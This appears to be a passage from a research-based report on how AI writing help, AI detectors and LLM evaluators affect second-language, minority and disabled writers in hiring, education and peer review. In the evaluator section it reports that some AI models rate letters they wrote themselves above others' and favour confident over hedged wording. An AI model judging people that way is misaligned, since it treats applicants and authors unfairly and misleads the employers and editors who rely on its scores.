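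The main results cover the 194,700 people who wrote something in their profile and got the site's approval. Within about a month, 3.34% of those with the tool had found work, compared with 3.09% of those without it. That is two to three more people in every thousand, or a relative increase of 8% (confidence interval 3% to 13%). Those with the tool did not send more applications or ask for more money, so the increase probably came from how employers reacted to the résumés. Among people who found hourly work, average pay was $18.62 with the tool and $17.17 without it (p = .059). But the tool also affected who found work, so this difference doesn't show that it raised anyone's pay.

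The researchers wanted to know why better writing helps. If good writing signals ability, as in Spence's theory, then employers who hired people because of corrected résumés should have been disappointed. If it only makes an applicant's skills easier to see, those employers should have been as satisfied as the others. Employers' private ratings averaged 8.84 out of 10 in both groups, which the researchers take as evidence for the second explanation. That would be good news for the nurse, whose English mostly hides skills she has.

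The ratings are weaker evidence than they seem. Of every 108 people who found work with the tool, about 100 would have found it anyway. If the other eight had been rated a full point lower, the average rating would have dropped by only about 0.07, which is no more than the standard error. The researchers write that they could have detected a gap of 0.2 standard deviations, or about half a point, but that looks far too optimistic, because their own simulation rules out only a much larger gap of around 2.3 points.

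The trial did not record first languages, but it did record where people logged in.

| Country | Found work without the tool | Found work with the tool | Relative increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| US, UK, Canada or Australia | 5.14% | 5.52% | 7% |
| Elsewhere | 2.63% | 2.86% | 8% |

The tool improved spelling more for people outside the four English-speaking countries, but their chances of finding work rose by about the same percentage as everyone else's. They remained about half as likely to find work as people in those countries. The estimates are too imprecise to rule out a moderately larger benefit for one group. Still, spelling was evidently not the main reason for the gap, which could also reflect differences in skills, time zones or employers' preferences.

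### What a tailored letter was worth

Unlike a corrected résumé, which can be reused for every application, a good cover letter has to fit the job. On Freelancer.com, applicants name a price and write a short proposal that works like a cover letter. Galdin and Silbert studied 2.7 million applications for about 61,000 coding jobs, posted between January 2021 and July 2024 with budgets of $30 to $250. They used an AI model to score about 1.6 million of the proposals from 0 to 18. Most of the points were for signs that the applicant had read the job post and understood the task. The rest were for qualities that can stay the same from one proposal to the next, such as relevant experience and clear English.

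They then estimated how much more an applicant with a better proposal could charge without becoming less likely to get the job. The table shows this amount for a one-standard-deviation improvement in the proposal and in the site's reputation score, which summarizes a worker's past jobs and reviews.

| Improvement of one standard deviation in | Before ChatGPT | Spring and summer 2024 |
|---|---|---|
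| Tailoring of the proposal | $25.67 | $14.85 |
| Reputation | $27.96 | $46.24 |

Before ChatGPT, when the average applicant asked for about $149, a well-tailored proposal was worth a good deal. Employers had reason to value it because better-tailored proposals took longer to write (though the average was only a minute and a half) and their writers more often finished the job with a five-star rating. By 2024, a proposal's tailoring score no longer predicted good work. Among proposals written with the site's own AI tool, those that took less time scored higher.

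Before ChatGPT, employers paid extra for applicants who tailored their letters to the job post but not, as far as Galdin and Silbert could detect, for general qualities that included clear English. Poor English may still have hurt applicants, because the score for it was crude and was combined with three others. But the finding suggests that a chatbot that only corrects an applicant's grammar preserves most of what these employers were looking for, while one that reads the job post and writes the letter does not.

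### Simulating a market without letters

The change in prices doesn't show who gains and who loses when letters stop being informative. Galdin and Silbert estimated this with a model in which programmers choose both a price and how much effort to put into the proposal. They assumed that effort is easier for abler programmers, using this formula:

cost of effort = effort² / (2 × exp(ability))

The researchers could not observe ability, so they inferred it from what programmers did. Suppose that a little more effort would raise two programmers' expected profit by the same amount, but one stops after one unit of effort and the other after three. In the model, this means that effort is three times as costly for the first programmer, and that the second has greater ability. The researchers repeated this calculation for every applicant with usable data to estimate the spread of ability, then used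 employers' choices to estimate how much employers would pay for greater ability. One standard deviation of ability was worth about $52 to them.

The researchers then removed the proposals from the model. Programmers could compete only on price, and employers had to judge them by the average ability of people with a similar reputation, region and time of applying. Those characteristics explained only about 3% of the differences in ability. More capable programmers also tended to need somewhat higher pay to take a job, so they could not easily undercut the others. This is why, as mentioned earlier, hiring fell by 19% for the top fifth by ability and rose by 14% for the bottom fifth. Average pay fell by 5%, and employers ended up about as well off as before because the savings made up for the weaker hires.

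"Ability" here means whatever makes someone willing to put effort into a proposal. This is a reasonable proxy because effort predicted five-star work, but it could underrate people writing in a second language. The researchers adjusted for writing speed by counting effort according to what it usually produces, so a programmer who needs three minutes to write in English what others write in one may count as making little effort and look less able than they are. If the bottom fifth includes many such people, some of the jobs that go to weak programmers in the model would really go to good ones who write slowly.

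### Help for one applicant and help for everyone

AI help can improve one applicant's chances while making letters less useful to everyone. Suppose ten equally good nurses apply for one job, and the employer is twice as likely to choose a nurse with a well-written letter as a nurse with a clumsy one.

| Whose letters are well written | Chance for a nurse with a good letter | Chance for a nurse with a clumsy letter |
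|---|---|---|
| Nobody's | – | 10% |
| One nurse's | 18% | 9% |
| Nine nurses' | 11% | 5% |
| Everybody's | 10% | – |

The first nurse to use a chatbot greatly improves her chance of being hired, mostly by slightly lowering each of the other applicants' chances. If all ten nurses started with equal chances, they are back where they started once everyone uses one. But suppose nine are native speakers who always wrote well, and the tenth, who is not, starts with a 5% chance. When everyone uses a chatbot, her chance rises to 10%, because the letters no longer distinguish between applicants and so no longer count against her. She benefits only if Ms. Hall doesn't start relying on something else that counts against her.

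The résumé trial resembles the early stage of this process. The applicants with the tool were newcomers competing with many established workers, and employers had no reason to read résumés differently. Van Inwegen and her co-authors could not tell whether the extra jobs were taken from other applicants, and they expected better writing technology to eventually ruin prose as a signal.

In April 2023, Freelancer.com gave members on its larger paid plans a button that drafts a proposal from the job post. Cui and colleagues compared members with and without the button before and after its launch, using data on 5.8 million applications for web programming and internet marketing jobs. They estimate that access raised the chance that an employer would contact the applicant by 0.38 percentage points, or about 5%. They call this result only suggestive because small differences in the two groups' existing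 trends could explain it.

The effect on the whole market is clearer. After the launch, the link between how closely a letter matched the job post and whether the employer got in touch weakened by 52%. It weakened by 70% for letters written with the button and by 36% for other letters. Some applicants who didn't use the button may have used ChatGPT, but those who still tailored their letters by hand presumably lost part of their advantage too. The drop was larger among employers who had recently hired someone on the site, perhaps because they knew what letters used to look like.

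The real market changed less than the simulated one. Cui and colleagues found no change in how many jobs employers filled or what they paid in the first few months, perhaps because letters still carried some information and employers could turn to reviews. Workers sent over three-quarters of the AI drafts within a minute. When the same worker spent about three minutes longer on a draft, the chance of a job offer was 0.29 percentage points higher, compared with an average of 0.44%. But workers may have spent more time on the jobs that suited them best, so the editing itself may have helped much less than this difference suggests.

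### Earnings of non-native freelancers

Cao and Li's study of Upwork, described in Wong's *Levelling the playing field* (2025), comes closest to showing how these changes affected second-language writers. It compared native and non-native English speakers over the eleven months before and after ChatGPT's release. Work declined for both groups, but less for non-native speakers, whose total earnings improved by 5.5% relative to those of native speakers. Non-native speakers also won larger contracts and found more clients in rich countries.

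Part of this gain probably had nothing to do with ChatGPT. When Cao and Li used only data from before ChatGPT's release and pretended it had come out a year earlier, they still found a relative gain of 3.2%, so non-native speakers were apparently already catching up. Subtracting that from the original estimate leaves about 2.3%, but this is a rough figure because the trend could have sped up or slowed down even without ChatGPT.

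Better letters may not explain the rest either. ChatGPT can help a programmer write code as well as a proposal, and a freelancer who writes clearer messages to clients may get more repeat work. The comparison also assumes that ChatGPT had little effect on native speakers. If it took writing jobs away from them, non-native speakers would gain relative to them without earning any more. Still, the result counts against the idea that second-language freelancers lost more when letters stopped working as a signal than they gained from better English, at least in ChatGPT's first year.

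### Telling experts from novices

Cowgill and colleagues tested how much readers can learn about a writer from AI-assisted text. They had 343 people write pitches for two fields, only one of which they had worked in. Job applicants wrote about data science and management consulting, and entrepreneurs wrote about retail and education. Everyone first wrote without ChatGPT and could then use it to rewrite the pitch. Another 801 people who had experience hiring or investing in the field each read eight pitches and estimated the probability that the writer was an expert. Unlike most employers, these readers knew which pitches had been written with ChatGPT.

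Readers thought the AI-assisted pitches were slightly better but did not think their writers were more expert. On average, they put the chance that a writer was an expert at 45% with or without ChatGPT, so they seem to have given the better writing little weight. They also became less confident in their answers. The share of answers that were confident and correct fell from 22% to 19%, and the share that were confident and wrong fell from 17% to 16%.

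The 4–9% increase in errors mentioned earlier depends on how errors are measured. The average squared error, a standard measure for probability estimates, rose only from 0.30 to 0.31 with ChatGPT, which could easily be chance. The readers' estimates were already poor without ChatGPT, since answering "50%" every time would have produced a lower error of 0.25. The readers could tell experts from novices slightly better than chance, but their overconfidence made their estimates less accurate than that constant answer.

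For writers from non-English-speaking countries, errors fell by about 16% on the researchers' logarithmic scale, but readers' uncertainty, the other measure, showed no clear improvement. ChatGPT also seemed to raise the rated quality of these writers' pitches less, by about 2% compared with 7% for writers from English-speaking countries, though that difference is uncertain too (p of about .09). If the pattern holds, ChatGPT makes it easier to recognize an experienced nurse who writes in her second language, without helping an inexperienced one pass for an expert.

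### What employers use instead

In Cui and colleagues' data from Freelancer.com, the link between an applicant's reputation and being contacted grew by 22% as cover letters became less influential. The shift came within months and without a large rise in applications, which suggests that employers trusted the letters less and were not just overwhelmed by applicants. Too many applications could have had a similar effect, because the site lists applicants with the best reputations first and the average coding job in Galdin and Silbert's data drew 63 applications after ChatGPT, up from 29.

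Reviews favor people who already have work. Most applicants for coding jobs on the site have never been hired there, and a good letter used to be one of their few ways to stand out. Relying on reviews therefore disadvantages newcomers, whatever their first language. A second-language freelancer with fifty good reviews may well be better off than before, and van Inwegen and her co-authors cite earlier research in which hiring biases on such sites tended to shrink as workers or employers gained experience. The nurse is in a worse position if her references are in another language and from a hospital Ms. Hall has never heard of.

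Employers may also rely more on where an applicant lives. Galdin and Silbert estimate that even before ChatGPT, employers valued a programmer in South Asia about $49 less than one in an English-speaking country when price and the ability shown by the proposal were equal. They valued programmers elsewhere in Europe about $26 more than those in English-speaking countries, so a preference for native English can't be the main explanation. The model can't separate dislike of a group from beliefs about skills that proposals don't show. A programmer in India who can no longer stand out through a good proposal still faces the $49 disadvantage.

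Outside freelance sites, employers are more likely to use interviews, which hiring evaluators in a follow-up survey by Cowgill and colleagues named most often as their preferred alternative to text. In the main experiment, readers also said they would pay an average of $39.37 for a background check or market research when the writer had used ChatGPT, compared with $37.27 otherwise. But an interview also reveals the applicant's accent, skin color and perhaps a stutter. Extra checks take time, so an employer may do them only for a short list chosen in some other way.

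Cowgill and colleagues raise the possibility that employers will turn to demographic characteristics, as some did after American "ban the box" laws stopped them from asking applicants about criminal records. Nobody in these studies sent employers the same AI-written letter under different names, so the studies can't show whether this is happening. The shift toward reputation shows that employers look for other signals when letters lose value, and a name or a country is easier to check than most.

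### When the evaluator writes with AI

AI suggestions can also change a hiring decision when the evaluator uses them. In an experiment described by the University of Chicago, 672 people read closely matched résumés from "Jennifer" and "John" for a financial analyst job, then wrote an evaluation of each from memory while an AI tool suggested phrases. The suggestions for John were always neutral. When those for Jennifer were neutral or stressed her warmth, participants proposed a significantly lower salary for her than for John. When the tool suggested phrases such as "analytical and logical approach" for her, the gap largely disappeared, and participants were more likely to trust her to lead a difficult project but less likely to say they would enjoy working with her. This fits older findings that people penalize women who seem assertive, so the tool shifted part of the bias from pay to likability.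 The participants were not spending their own money, and a manager who had to work with Jennifer every day might care more than they did about how likable she seemed.

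## When software judges the text: AI detectors and AI evaluators

Teachers, editors and employers now often see a text together with a score from software. The score may come from an AI *detector*, which estimates whether AI wrote the text, or from an AI *evaluator*, an LLM that rates the text or its writer. Suppose Ms. Hall's recruitment system shows "92% AI" next to the nurse's letter. The score makes a vague suspicion look like a measurement, and she has no way to check it. With an evaluator, she may never open the letter, because the system gave it 4 out of 10 and showed her only the applicants above 6.

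AI detectors are best known for their use in education. The Markup's *AI Detection Tools Falsely Accuse International Students of Cheating* (2023) reports that Turnitin, a plagiarism checker used by over 16,000 institutions, began flagging AI writing in April 2023.

### Why simple English can look machine-made

An LLM writes by repeatedly choosing a likely next token, which is a word or part of a word. Its text therefore tends to be easy for another LLM to predict, and many detectors look for this. Al Ali, Helcl and Libovický (2026), in *Different Time, Different Language*, describe the calculation. A language model goes through the text and gives each token a probability based on the tokens before it. The detector then averages the results:

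entropy = −(1/N) × [log P(token 1) + … + log P(token N)]

perplexity = e^entropy

If the model gave every token a probability of 1/12, the entropy would be log 12, or about 2.5, and the perplexity would be 12. This is the same uncertainty as choosing among twelve equally likely tokens each time. The lower the perplexity, the more the text looks AI-generated.

Writing in a second language can raise or lower perplexity. Common words and stock phrases, such as the nurse's "old people", lower it, while mistakes such as "I work since six years" raise it. In English, vocabulary seems to matter more. TOEFL essays by Chinese students had an average entropy of 2.5 (a perplexity of about 12), compared with 2.99 (about 20) for essays by American eighth-graders. In Czech, which has many more word endings to get wrong, learners' essays were less predictable than those of native pupils, with an average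 entropy of 3.48 compared with 3.19. An English learner who no longer makes mistakes but still has a small vocabulary may therefore write the most machine-like text.

Other detectors, called classifiers, learn from labeled examples of human and AI text. They can use any feature that separates the two, so they may avoid the problem with simple vocabulary or have a different problem that is harder to spot.

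### False flags in 2023 and in newer tests

The best-known evidence of bias is a 2023 study in which Liang and colleagues ran seven detectors on 91 TOEFL essays and 88 American essays, all written by humans. On average, the detectors wrongly flagged 61.3% of the TOEFL essays and 5.1% of the American ones as AI-written.

The two groups differed in age and topic as well as language, so the researchers also had ChatGPT change the wording of the essays. *Computational Approaches to Understanding Large Language Model Impact on Writing* recounts that the detectors flagged more of the American essays after ChatGPT simplified their vocabulary. They flagged far fewer of the TOEFL essays after it made the vocabulary sound more native, so a student at that time could avoid a false accusation by having ChatGPT revise an essay's wording.

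These figures no longer describe current detectors. Al Ali and colleagues ran the same essays through Plagramme, a commercial detector, which flagged 23.1% of the TOEFL essays and none of the American ones. In 2023, even the best detector flagged 48% of the TOEFL essays. Plagramme's scores had almost no relationship with perplexity, so something else must explain the remaining gap. In Czech, the researchers found no consistent bias against learners. But the English test covered only one product and 91 essays, and the company could have trained its detector on those essays, which researchers have used for years.

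Park, Jeong and Kim (2026), in *Style as a Confound*, collected 135,389 manuscripts that second-language authors had sent to an editing company, along with the versions edited by native speakers. The share of pre-2023 originals flagged as AI-written ranged from 0% to 100% across thirteen freely available detectors. Human editing reduced false flags with some detectors and increased them with others. The rate fell from 16.7% to 7.6% with a classifier called MAGE, but rose from 25.2% to 31.6% with Fast-DetectGPT, which relies on how predictable the text is.

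A detector that flags every manuscript is useless, but this study had no manuscripts by native speakers for comparison, so it can't show that the detector is biased. The study also left out the commercial detectors that universities mostly pay for. One of the researchers works for the editing company, which has an interest in how detectors treat edited text.

Two commercial detectors, Pangram and GPTZero, did much better with older texts, flagging none of 306 research abstracts from 2013–2015 in *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity* (Karr, Khvatskii and colleagues, 2026). HEPI's *AI detectors and the fairness gap* mentions another study with no false flags among 160 student assignments. With samples of this size, the true rates of false flags could still be as high as about 1% and 2%, respectively. Karr and colleagues also did not separate authors by first language, and a low average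 can hide a higher rate for one group. The Brighter Side of News' *AI has a hidden bias against non-native English authors, study finds* describes a 2025 comparison in which the most accurate detector was also the most biased against non-native authors.

The rate of false flags also depends on a detector's settings. In *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized* (2026), GPTZero and Pangram rarely flagged essays written before ChatGPT as "AI". GPTZero's false flags became about ten times as common when the researchers also counted "mixed" labels and accepted less confident results. An applicant's risk also grows with the number of essays submitted. If each essay has a 1% chance of a false flag and the errors are independent, an applicant who submits five has nearly a 5% chance of at least one. If the errors depend on the applicant's style, fewer applicants will be falsely flagged,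 but those applicants will be flagged repeatedly.

The one direct test of whether detectors flag autistic writers more often found a small difference. *The Misclassification of Autistic Writing as AI-Generated* compared about 60,000 Reddit posts from forums for autistic people and from general forums. A detector flagged 1.9% of the posts from the autism forums and 1.5% of those from the general forums. With every post cut to 300 words, the figures were 1.7% and 1.2%. The posts from the autism forums were not more predictable on average, so predictability can't explain the gap. However, OpenAI built this detector in 2019 for a much older model, and the researchers had to guess who was autistic from the forum alone.

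### What a small error rate does to honest writers

Suppose students submit 1,000 essays, 100 of them written by AI. A detector catches 90% of the AI essays and wrongly flags 2% of the other 900, which gives 90 correct accusations and 18 false ones. Now suppose it wrongly flags 6% of the essays that second-language writers wrote themselves. The table shows the results for 1,000 essays submitted by these writers, first with 100 AI essays and then with more. All the numbers are invented.

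| False-flag rate | AI essays | Correct flags | False flags | Share of flags that are false |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 100 | 90 | 18 | 17% |
| 6% | 100 | 90 | 54 | 38% |
| 6% | 300 | 270 | 42 | 13% |

At the higher error rate, with the same amount of AI use, more than a third of the accusations are false. If second-language writers made up a fifth of a class, they would receive over two-fifths of the false accusations.

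In the last row, an honest second-language writer is still three times as likely to be falsely accused as an honest first-language writer, even though a flag is more likely to be correct than in the first row. Flags are more reliable there because more of the group use AI. A university that checked only what share of its accusations were correct would miss this disparity.

### When AI polished a human text

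In the example, every essay is either AI-written or human-written. The nurse's corrected letter is neither, because the facts and their order are hers but some of the wording is a chatbot's. Karr and colleagues tested something similar by having Gemini 3 Flash either rewrite an existing abstract or write a new one from the full article. The table shows how many of the 306 abstracts from 2013–2015 the detectors flagged in each version.

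| Version | Pangram | GPTZero |
|---|---|---|
| The authors' own | 0% | 0% |
| AI rewrote the authors' abstract | 64% | 38% |
| AI wrote a new abstract | 97% | 84% |

For abstracts from 2023–2025, the detectors flagged 80% and 49% of the rewritten versions. Some of the original authors may already have used AI, so the older abstracts are a more reliable test.

Karr and colleagues describe these flags as a risk of false positives, but AI had changed the words, so the detectors were not exactly wrong. The mistake comes when a teacher takes a flag to mean that the student didn't do the thinking. The detectors flagged new abstracts more often than rewritten ones, but a teacher can't tell from a single flag which kind of help the student had.

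The experiment probably overstates the risk from grammar correction, because the researchers asked Gemini to improve the prose and make it sound more human, not just to fix mistakes. Nobody has shown how often Pangram or GPTZero would flag a letter in which a chatbot changed only the verbs and articles.

In this study, text with long words and academic vocabulary got higher detector scores, whereas in 2023 text with simple vocabulary did. Detectors could therefore wrongly flag writers with a formal textbook style. But the researchers analyzed the original abstracts and Gemini's rewrites together, so the result may only show that Gemini tends to use long words.

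### Students who challenged an accusation

Orion Newby, an autistic student at Adelphi University in New York, submitted a history essay in November 2024 after working on it with a tutor from the university's support program. His professor gave it a zero and reported him, citing a Turnitin score of 100%. Newby denied using AI and sent the university results from two other detectors, both of which rated the essay as human-written. The university ordered him to attend a plagiarism workshop and rejected his appeal.

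In January, Judge Randy Sue Marber annulled the finding against Newby and ordered the university to clear his record (*Matter of Newby v Adelphi Univ*, 2026). Her reasons were that a later email from the professor had undermined the accusation, that Newby had no adviser of his choice, and that the university had ignored his evidence. The official who decided the case had also decided the appeal. She did not rule on whether Turnitin is accurate. According to Newsday, the university defended Turnitin as reliable in its court filings, and Newby's family spent a six-figure sum on the case. Few students could afford that. The penalty was a workshop, though a second finding could have led to his expulsion.

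Students in England and Wales can complain to an ombudsman, the Office of the Independent Adjudicator (OIA). One of the cases in the OIA's *AI and academic misconduct* (2025) concerns an autistic student who got a zero for an essay. Detection software had flagged an earlier essay by the student, and the university had accepted that no AI was involved. The ombudsman upheld the complaint because the university had not properly considered the student's notes and planning. The university then reconsidered the case and found no misconduct.

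In another case, a university gave a zero to an international student who had used Grammarly and believed this was allowed because English was not their first language. The OIA upheld the complaint because the student had not had a fair chance to respond. A third student said in an oral exam about the assignment that they had used Google to find synonyms, and the misconduct panel treated this as an admission of paraphrasing with AI. The OIA criticized that university for not considering whether Turnitin might be less reliable for non-native speakers, but upheld only part of the complaint because the student had received more help from another person than the rules allowed.

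Times Higher Education's *Students win plagiarism appeals over generative AI detection tool* (2025) reports that the ombudsman's guidance puts the burden of proof on the university. Under the guidance, universities should also consider whether their assumptions about AI are biased against the writing of disabled or second-language students.

Other students have had less success. A French-born student in Yale's executive MBA program sued for discrimination after being accused of using AI in an exam. According to Archer Law's *When the Algorithm Is Wrong*, Yale suspended him for a year, reportedly for not being forthcoming in the investigation. A judge refused to pause the suspension while the case continues. GradPilot's *AI Cheating Lawsuits Tracker* (2026) reports that an international doctoral student at the University of Minnesota lost his appeal against expulsion in February 2026 because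 the university had followed its own procedures.

Cases like these can't show whether universities accuse second-language or disabled students more often than others. The OIA says in its *Casework note* that it still receives few complaints about AI, but most accused students probably never complain to it. *University wrongly accuses students of using artificial intelligence to cheat* (Bergin, 2025) reports that one Australian university accused about 6,000 students of misconduct in a year, most often for using AI, and that many had done nothing wrong. *Catching the wrong students* (Aformeziem, 2026) notes that some universities, including Waterloo in Canada and Curtin in Australia, have stopped using Turnitin's AI detection.

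### LLMs that rate job applications

An AI evaluator can give a letter a low score without anyone accusing its writer of anything. In *AI evaluators favor job applications written by certain AI models*, Pagan, Ebling and colleagues (2026) tested whether the applicant's choice of chatbot affects that score. They used ten real job ads and fifty real CVs for each, half of which fit the job well and half moderately. Eleven AI models each wrote a cover letter for every candidate, and nine of those models rated the candidates from 1 to 10, producing 414,000 ratings.

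When the evaluators saw only the letters, letters by Gemini 3.5 Flash scored 0.45 points above the average for the same candidate. Letters by Llama-3.1-8B, a small model that runs on a laptop, scored 0.53 points below it. The largest advantage shrank to 0.12 points when the evaluators also saw the CV. Some models also favored their own letters. DeepSeek V4 Flash, for example, rated its own 0.22 points above average.

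To test whether such differences matter, the researchers gave the 25 stronger candidates letters written by one model and the 25 weaker candidates letters written by another. In the worst combination, 1.8 of the stronger candidates fell out of the top half because of the letters. About two would have fallen out anyway through random variation in the scores. The typical effect was smaller. An applicant without money would also probably use a free version of a major chatbot rather than run Llama on a laptop.

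No human wrote any of the letters, so the experiment can't show what happens to someone who writes her own. Pagan and colleagues cite an earlier study in which LLMs preferred résumés they had written over human-written equivalents 67–82% of the time. If that also holds for letters, Ms. Hall's evaluator would tend to prefer the nurse's letter after the same model had rewritten it.

The AI evaluators most strongly rewarded letters that closely matched the job ad. A chatbot can easily produce that match when it drafts a letter from the ad, but not when it only corrects grammar. Employers on Freelancer.com had by then begun to give such tailoring less weight, so an employer who relies on an AI evaluator may be rewarding a quality that other employers have learned to discount.

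### LLMs that review research papers

In *Style over Substance?*, Macharla Vasu, Joshi and colleagues (2026) tested the effect of language directly. They had Claude Opus 5 rewrite 504 papers submitted to the 2026 ICLR conference, half of them accepted, in several styles without changing the science. Native-like versions used a wider vocabulary and more varied sentences than non-native-like ones. Confident versions stated claims firmly, while cautious ones added words such as "appears" and "tends to". Six LLMs then reviewed every version.

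Native-like English made little difference. Depending on the reviewer, the native-like version got the higher score 0.9 to 1.3 times as often as the non-native-like one, and none of these differences was significant. But the confident version got the higher score 1.3 to 7 times as often as the cautious one. Claude Sonnet 4.6 would have accepted 21% of the papers only in the confident version and 2.8% only in the cautious version.

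The first result is encouraging for second-language scholars, but the non-native-like versions had no grammatical errors, so the study can't show how an LLM would treat English like that in the nurse's original message. Instructions could also bias the LLM reviewers. When the researchers told GPT-5.5 to give substantial weight to linguistic style and presentation, it favored the native-like version 6.8 times as often. An editor who adds a similar instruction could disadvantage second-language authors without mentioning English proficiency.

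The cautious versions were also unusually hesitant, with 13.6 hedging expressions per 1,000 words compared with 1.5 in the originals. All six reviewers rated them lower than the originals, but only two rated the confident versions significantly higher. Authors seem to have more to lose by sounding unsure than to gain by sounding bolder. Such ratings could still affect second-language and native writers unequally, because earlier research found that the two groups differ in how precisely they express certainty.

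LLMs that assess job interviews similarly favor confident answers over hedged ones. Kharchenko, Roosta and colleagues (2025), in *I Think, Therefore I Am Under-Qualified?*, gave seven models answers with the same content, either confident or full of phrases such as "I think". The hedged answers averaged 2.61 on a five-point scale and the confident ones 3.28, so hedging lowered the score by about 20%. The researchers worry that this hurts women, who hedge more in interviews, but the difference they cite is small (22.1 hedges per 1,000 words for women and 20.3 for men).

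### Whether polish protects a second-language writer

Whether AI polish helps or hurts a writer depends on the software judging the text. If Ms. Hall uses a detector like those of 2023, the nurse is probably less likely to be flagged with the chatbot's vocabulary than with her own. If Ms. Hall uses Pangram or GPTZero, the nurse is probably safer sending her own letter, since letting AI rewrite the text is the clearest way to get flagged. An AI evaluator is likely to prefer the AI-drafted letter, especially if it matches the job ad and has a confident tone.

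An employer can use both kinds of software on the same letter, so the draft that gets the nurse a higher rating may also be flagged as AI-written. No study has run second-language writers' original, corrected and AI-drafted texts through both, so nobody knows which effect is larger. The nurse also can't choose a version to suit the software, because applicants rarely know what an employer uses. A student accused of using AI can show a panel her notes and early drafts, but if Ms. Hall's system filters out the nurse's letter, the nurse may never learn that she had anything to explain.

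## What non-native, minority and disabled writers report

If the nurse has a chatbot correct everything she writes for six months, she may feel that people look down on her English less often. She may also feel worse about her English herself, because the chatbot changes something in every message. No published study appears to have measured perceived discrimination, stigma or belonging on an established scale among people writing with and without AI, so nobody knows which reaction is more common.

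The evidence comes mostly from interviews and online posts. Many of the writers describe relief because AI spares them judgments they expected from readers. Some of the same people say that the tools treat their way of writing as a mistake, and others worry about what readers will think if they notice the AI. Most of these studies involve between 9 and 20 people, so they can show what some writers feel but not how common those feelings are.

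Researchers could rely on an existing questionnaire, the Everyday Discrimination Scale, which health researchers have used since the 1990s. It asks how often other people treat respondents with less respect or act as if they are not smart, and what respondents think the main reason is. An employer could offer a chatbot to a random half of its staff who work in a second language, then give both halves the scale a few months later. The random choice matters because people who already feel judged may be the first to turn to AI, so in an ordinary survey AI users could report more discrimination than others even if AI had helped them.

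### Feeling that a tool suits people like oneself

The closest large experiment measured how writers felt about the tool rather than about other people. In *The Role of Inclusion, Control, and Ownership in Workplace AI-Mediated Communication*, Kadoma, Aubin Le Quéré and colleagues (2023) asked 738 American adults to write an email requesting a promotion. Some wrote alone, and others got suggestions from GPT-4 as they typed, in either a self-assured or a hesitant style. Earlier research describes men's talk in Western workplaces as more assertive, so the researchers thought self-assured suggestions might make women and gender minorities feel that the tool suited someone else.

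Afterward, participants rated two statements about the assistant. The table shows how many agreed.

| Group and style of suggestions | "Made for people like me" | Sounded like their own writing |
|---|---|---|
| Men, hesitant | 65.1% | 42.8% |
| Men, self-assured | 68.3% | 50.0% |
| Women and gender minorities, hesitant | 63.0% | 45.7% |
| Women and gender minorities, self-assured | 68.6% | 51.8% |

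Neither the style nor the participant's gender made a significant difference. More than nine in ten people in the second group were women, so the result provides little evidence about non-binary writers.

The assistant's style affected how much control people felt while writing. About 61% of those given hesitant suggestions felt a lot or a great deal of control, compared with about 49% of those given self-assured ones. The self-assured assistant also wrote more of the text (55% of the characters, compared with 45%), which may partly explain the difference. People who felt more included by the tool also felt more control and ownership, and this link was stronger among women and gender minorities. But Kadoma and colleagues could not randomly assign feelings of inclusion, so a participant who simply liked the assistant may have given high ratings on every question.

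The people who wrote alone had no assistant to rate, so the experiment can't show whether using AI made anyone feel more or less included than writing without it. It also leaves out how writers expect a manager to treat them. A woman can think a writing tool suits her well and still expect her boss to turn her down because she is a woman.

### Second-language writers

In *Writing back with AI* (Alhabbash, Al Mohammedi and colleagues, 2026), nine Arab students in the United Arab Emirates described using tools such as Grammarly and ChatGPT for academic English. Their first reaction was mostly relief. One student, Noor, said Grammarly was "like having a teacher who never made mistakes". Another, Raneem, used to accept every suggestion because English "still feels like something I must prove myself in". Bassam, a civil engineering student, was afraid his supervisor would judge his grammar, so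 he used AI to make his writing more formal even though it no longer sounded like him.

Bassam was trying to avoid a judgment he expected. He doesn't say that his supervisor had ever treated him unfairly, and a strict supervisor might object to the same mistakes from a native speaker. AI could relieve this kind of worry whether or not the reader is prejudiced.

The students became less comfortable when they noticed what the tools took out. Mohamad said that AI flattened his metaphors, and Abdulrahman said that it made his sentences shorter and colder, whereas writers in Arabic build up ideas slowly. Raneem said the corrections "made me feel like my English is not valid". This comes close to a report of discrimination, except that software made her feel this way. Most of the students kept using AI but described becoming choosier, for example by writing the first draft alone and then asking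 about particular passages, or by comparing their own version with the AI's and keeping the better one.

Alhabbash and colleagues chose these nine students from 32 people who answered a survey shared over WhatsApp. To be chosen, students had to have experienced "language decolonization" with AI, which roughly means they had come to question native-speaker English as the standard. Students who were simply happy with Grammarly were therefore unlikely to be interviewed. The students also described their move from trust to doubt to selective use from memory, so the change may have been less orderly than they reported.

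Writers' behavior shows some evidence of the same friction. In Agarwal and colleagues' experiment with Indian and American writers, the Indians accepted about 25% of the AI's suggestions and the Americans about 19%. But according to eWeek's *AI Writing Assistants Guilty of 'Cultural Stereotyping and Language Homogenization'*, the Indians were far more likely to change the suggestions afterward, which made the tool less useful to them.

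*Bridging or broadening Gaps?*, an experiment from the University of California, Riverside, found that non-native English writers favored AI text with simple vocabulary, while native writers tended to use AI text with advanced vocabulary. The 327 participants, all in the United States, wrote a cover letter for an imaginary job. Each then received an AI text with one of the two vocabulary levels and could use as much of it as they liked. The difference between native and non-native writers was most pronounced among people with little confidence in their own writing. Whether participants thought the AI text was better than their own did not explain the pattern.

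Non-native writers may have avoided words they couldn't check, or words that readers wouldn't believe were theirs. Native and non-native writers can use the same chatbot and still send letters that differ in style, and the researchers conclude that language gaps remain even with AI help. The plainer letters might not be worse, since many readers now take fancy vocabulary as a sign of AI.

The experiment measured confidence in writing, which is different from feeling less discriminated against. A chatbot could make the nurse quite sure that her letter has no mistakes, but she might still expect her surname to make Ms. Hall put it aside.

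### Black Americans and tools "built" for others

The 13 Black Americans in *Should AI Mimic People?* also had mixed feelings. The researchers interviewed them and watched them use Google Docs and ChatGPT. Many liked that the tools improved their style and made them look more professional. They also noticed that the software failed to recognize names and expressions common among Black Americans, and felt that "it wasn't built for us". Some found its corrections hurtful and feared that such tools would further marginalize their culture.

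Participants were also uncomfortable when the AI imitated African American English, because the imitation seemed to be based on assumptions about them, and they wondered where those assumptions came from. A tool that left a writer's names and phrases alone unless asked to change them might avoid both complaints.

In the promotion experiment, about two-thirds of participants agreed that the assistant was made for people like them. This doesn't necessarily contradict what the Black participants reported, because 62% of the experiment's sample was white and the researchers compared participants by gender. The 13 Black participants also discussed autocorrect and grammar checkers, which may flag an unfamiliar name each time someone types it. They were a narrow group too. The lead researcher recruited them through personal social media accounts, group chats and university Slack channels. All were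 under 45, and ten had at least a bachelor's degree. They all already used writing tools, so the study leaves out anyone who had felt too alienated to start.

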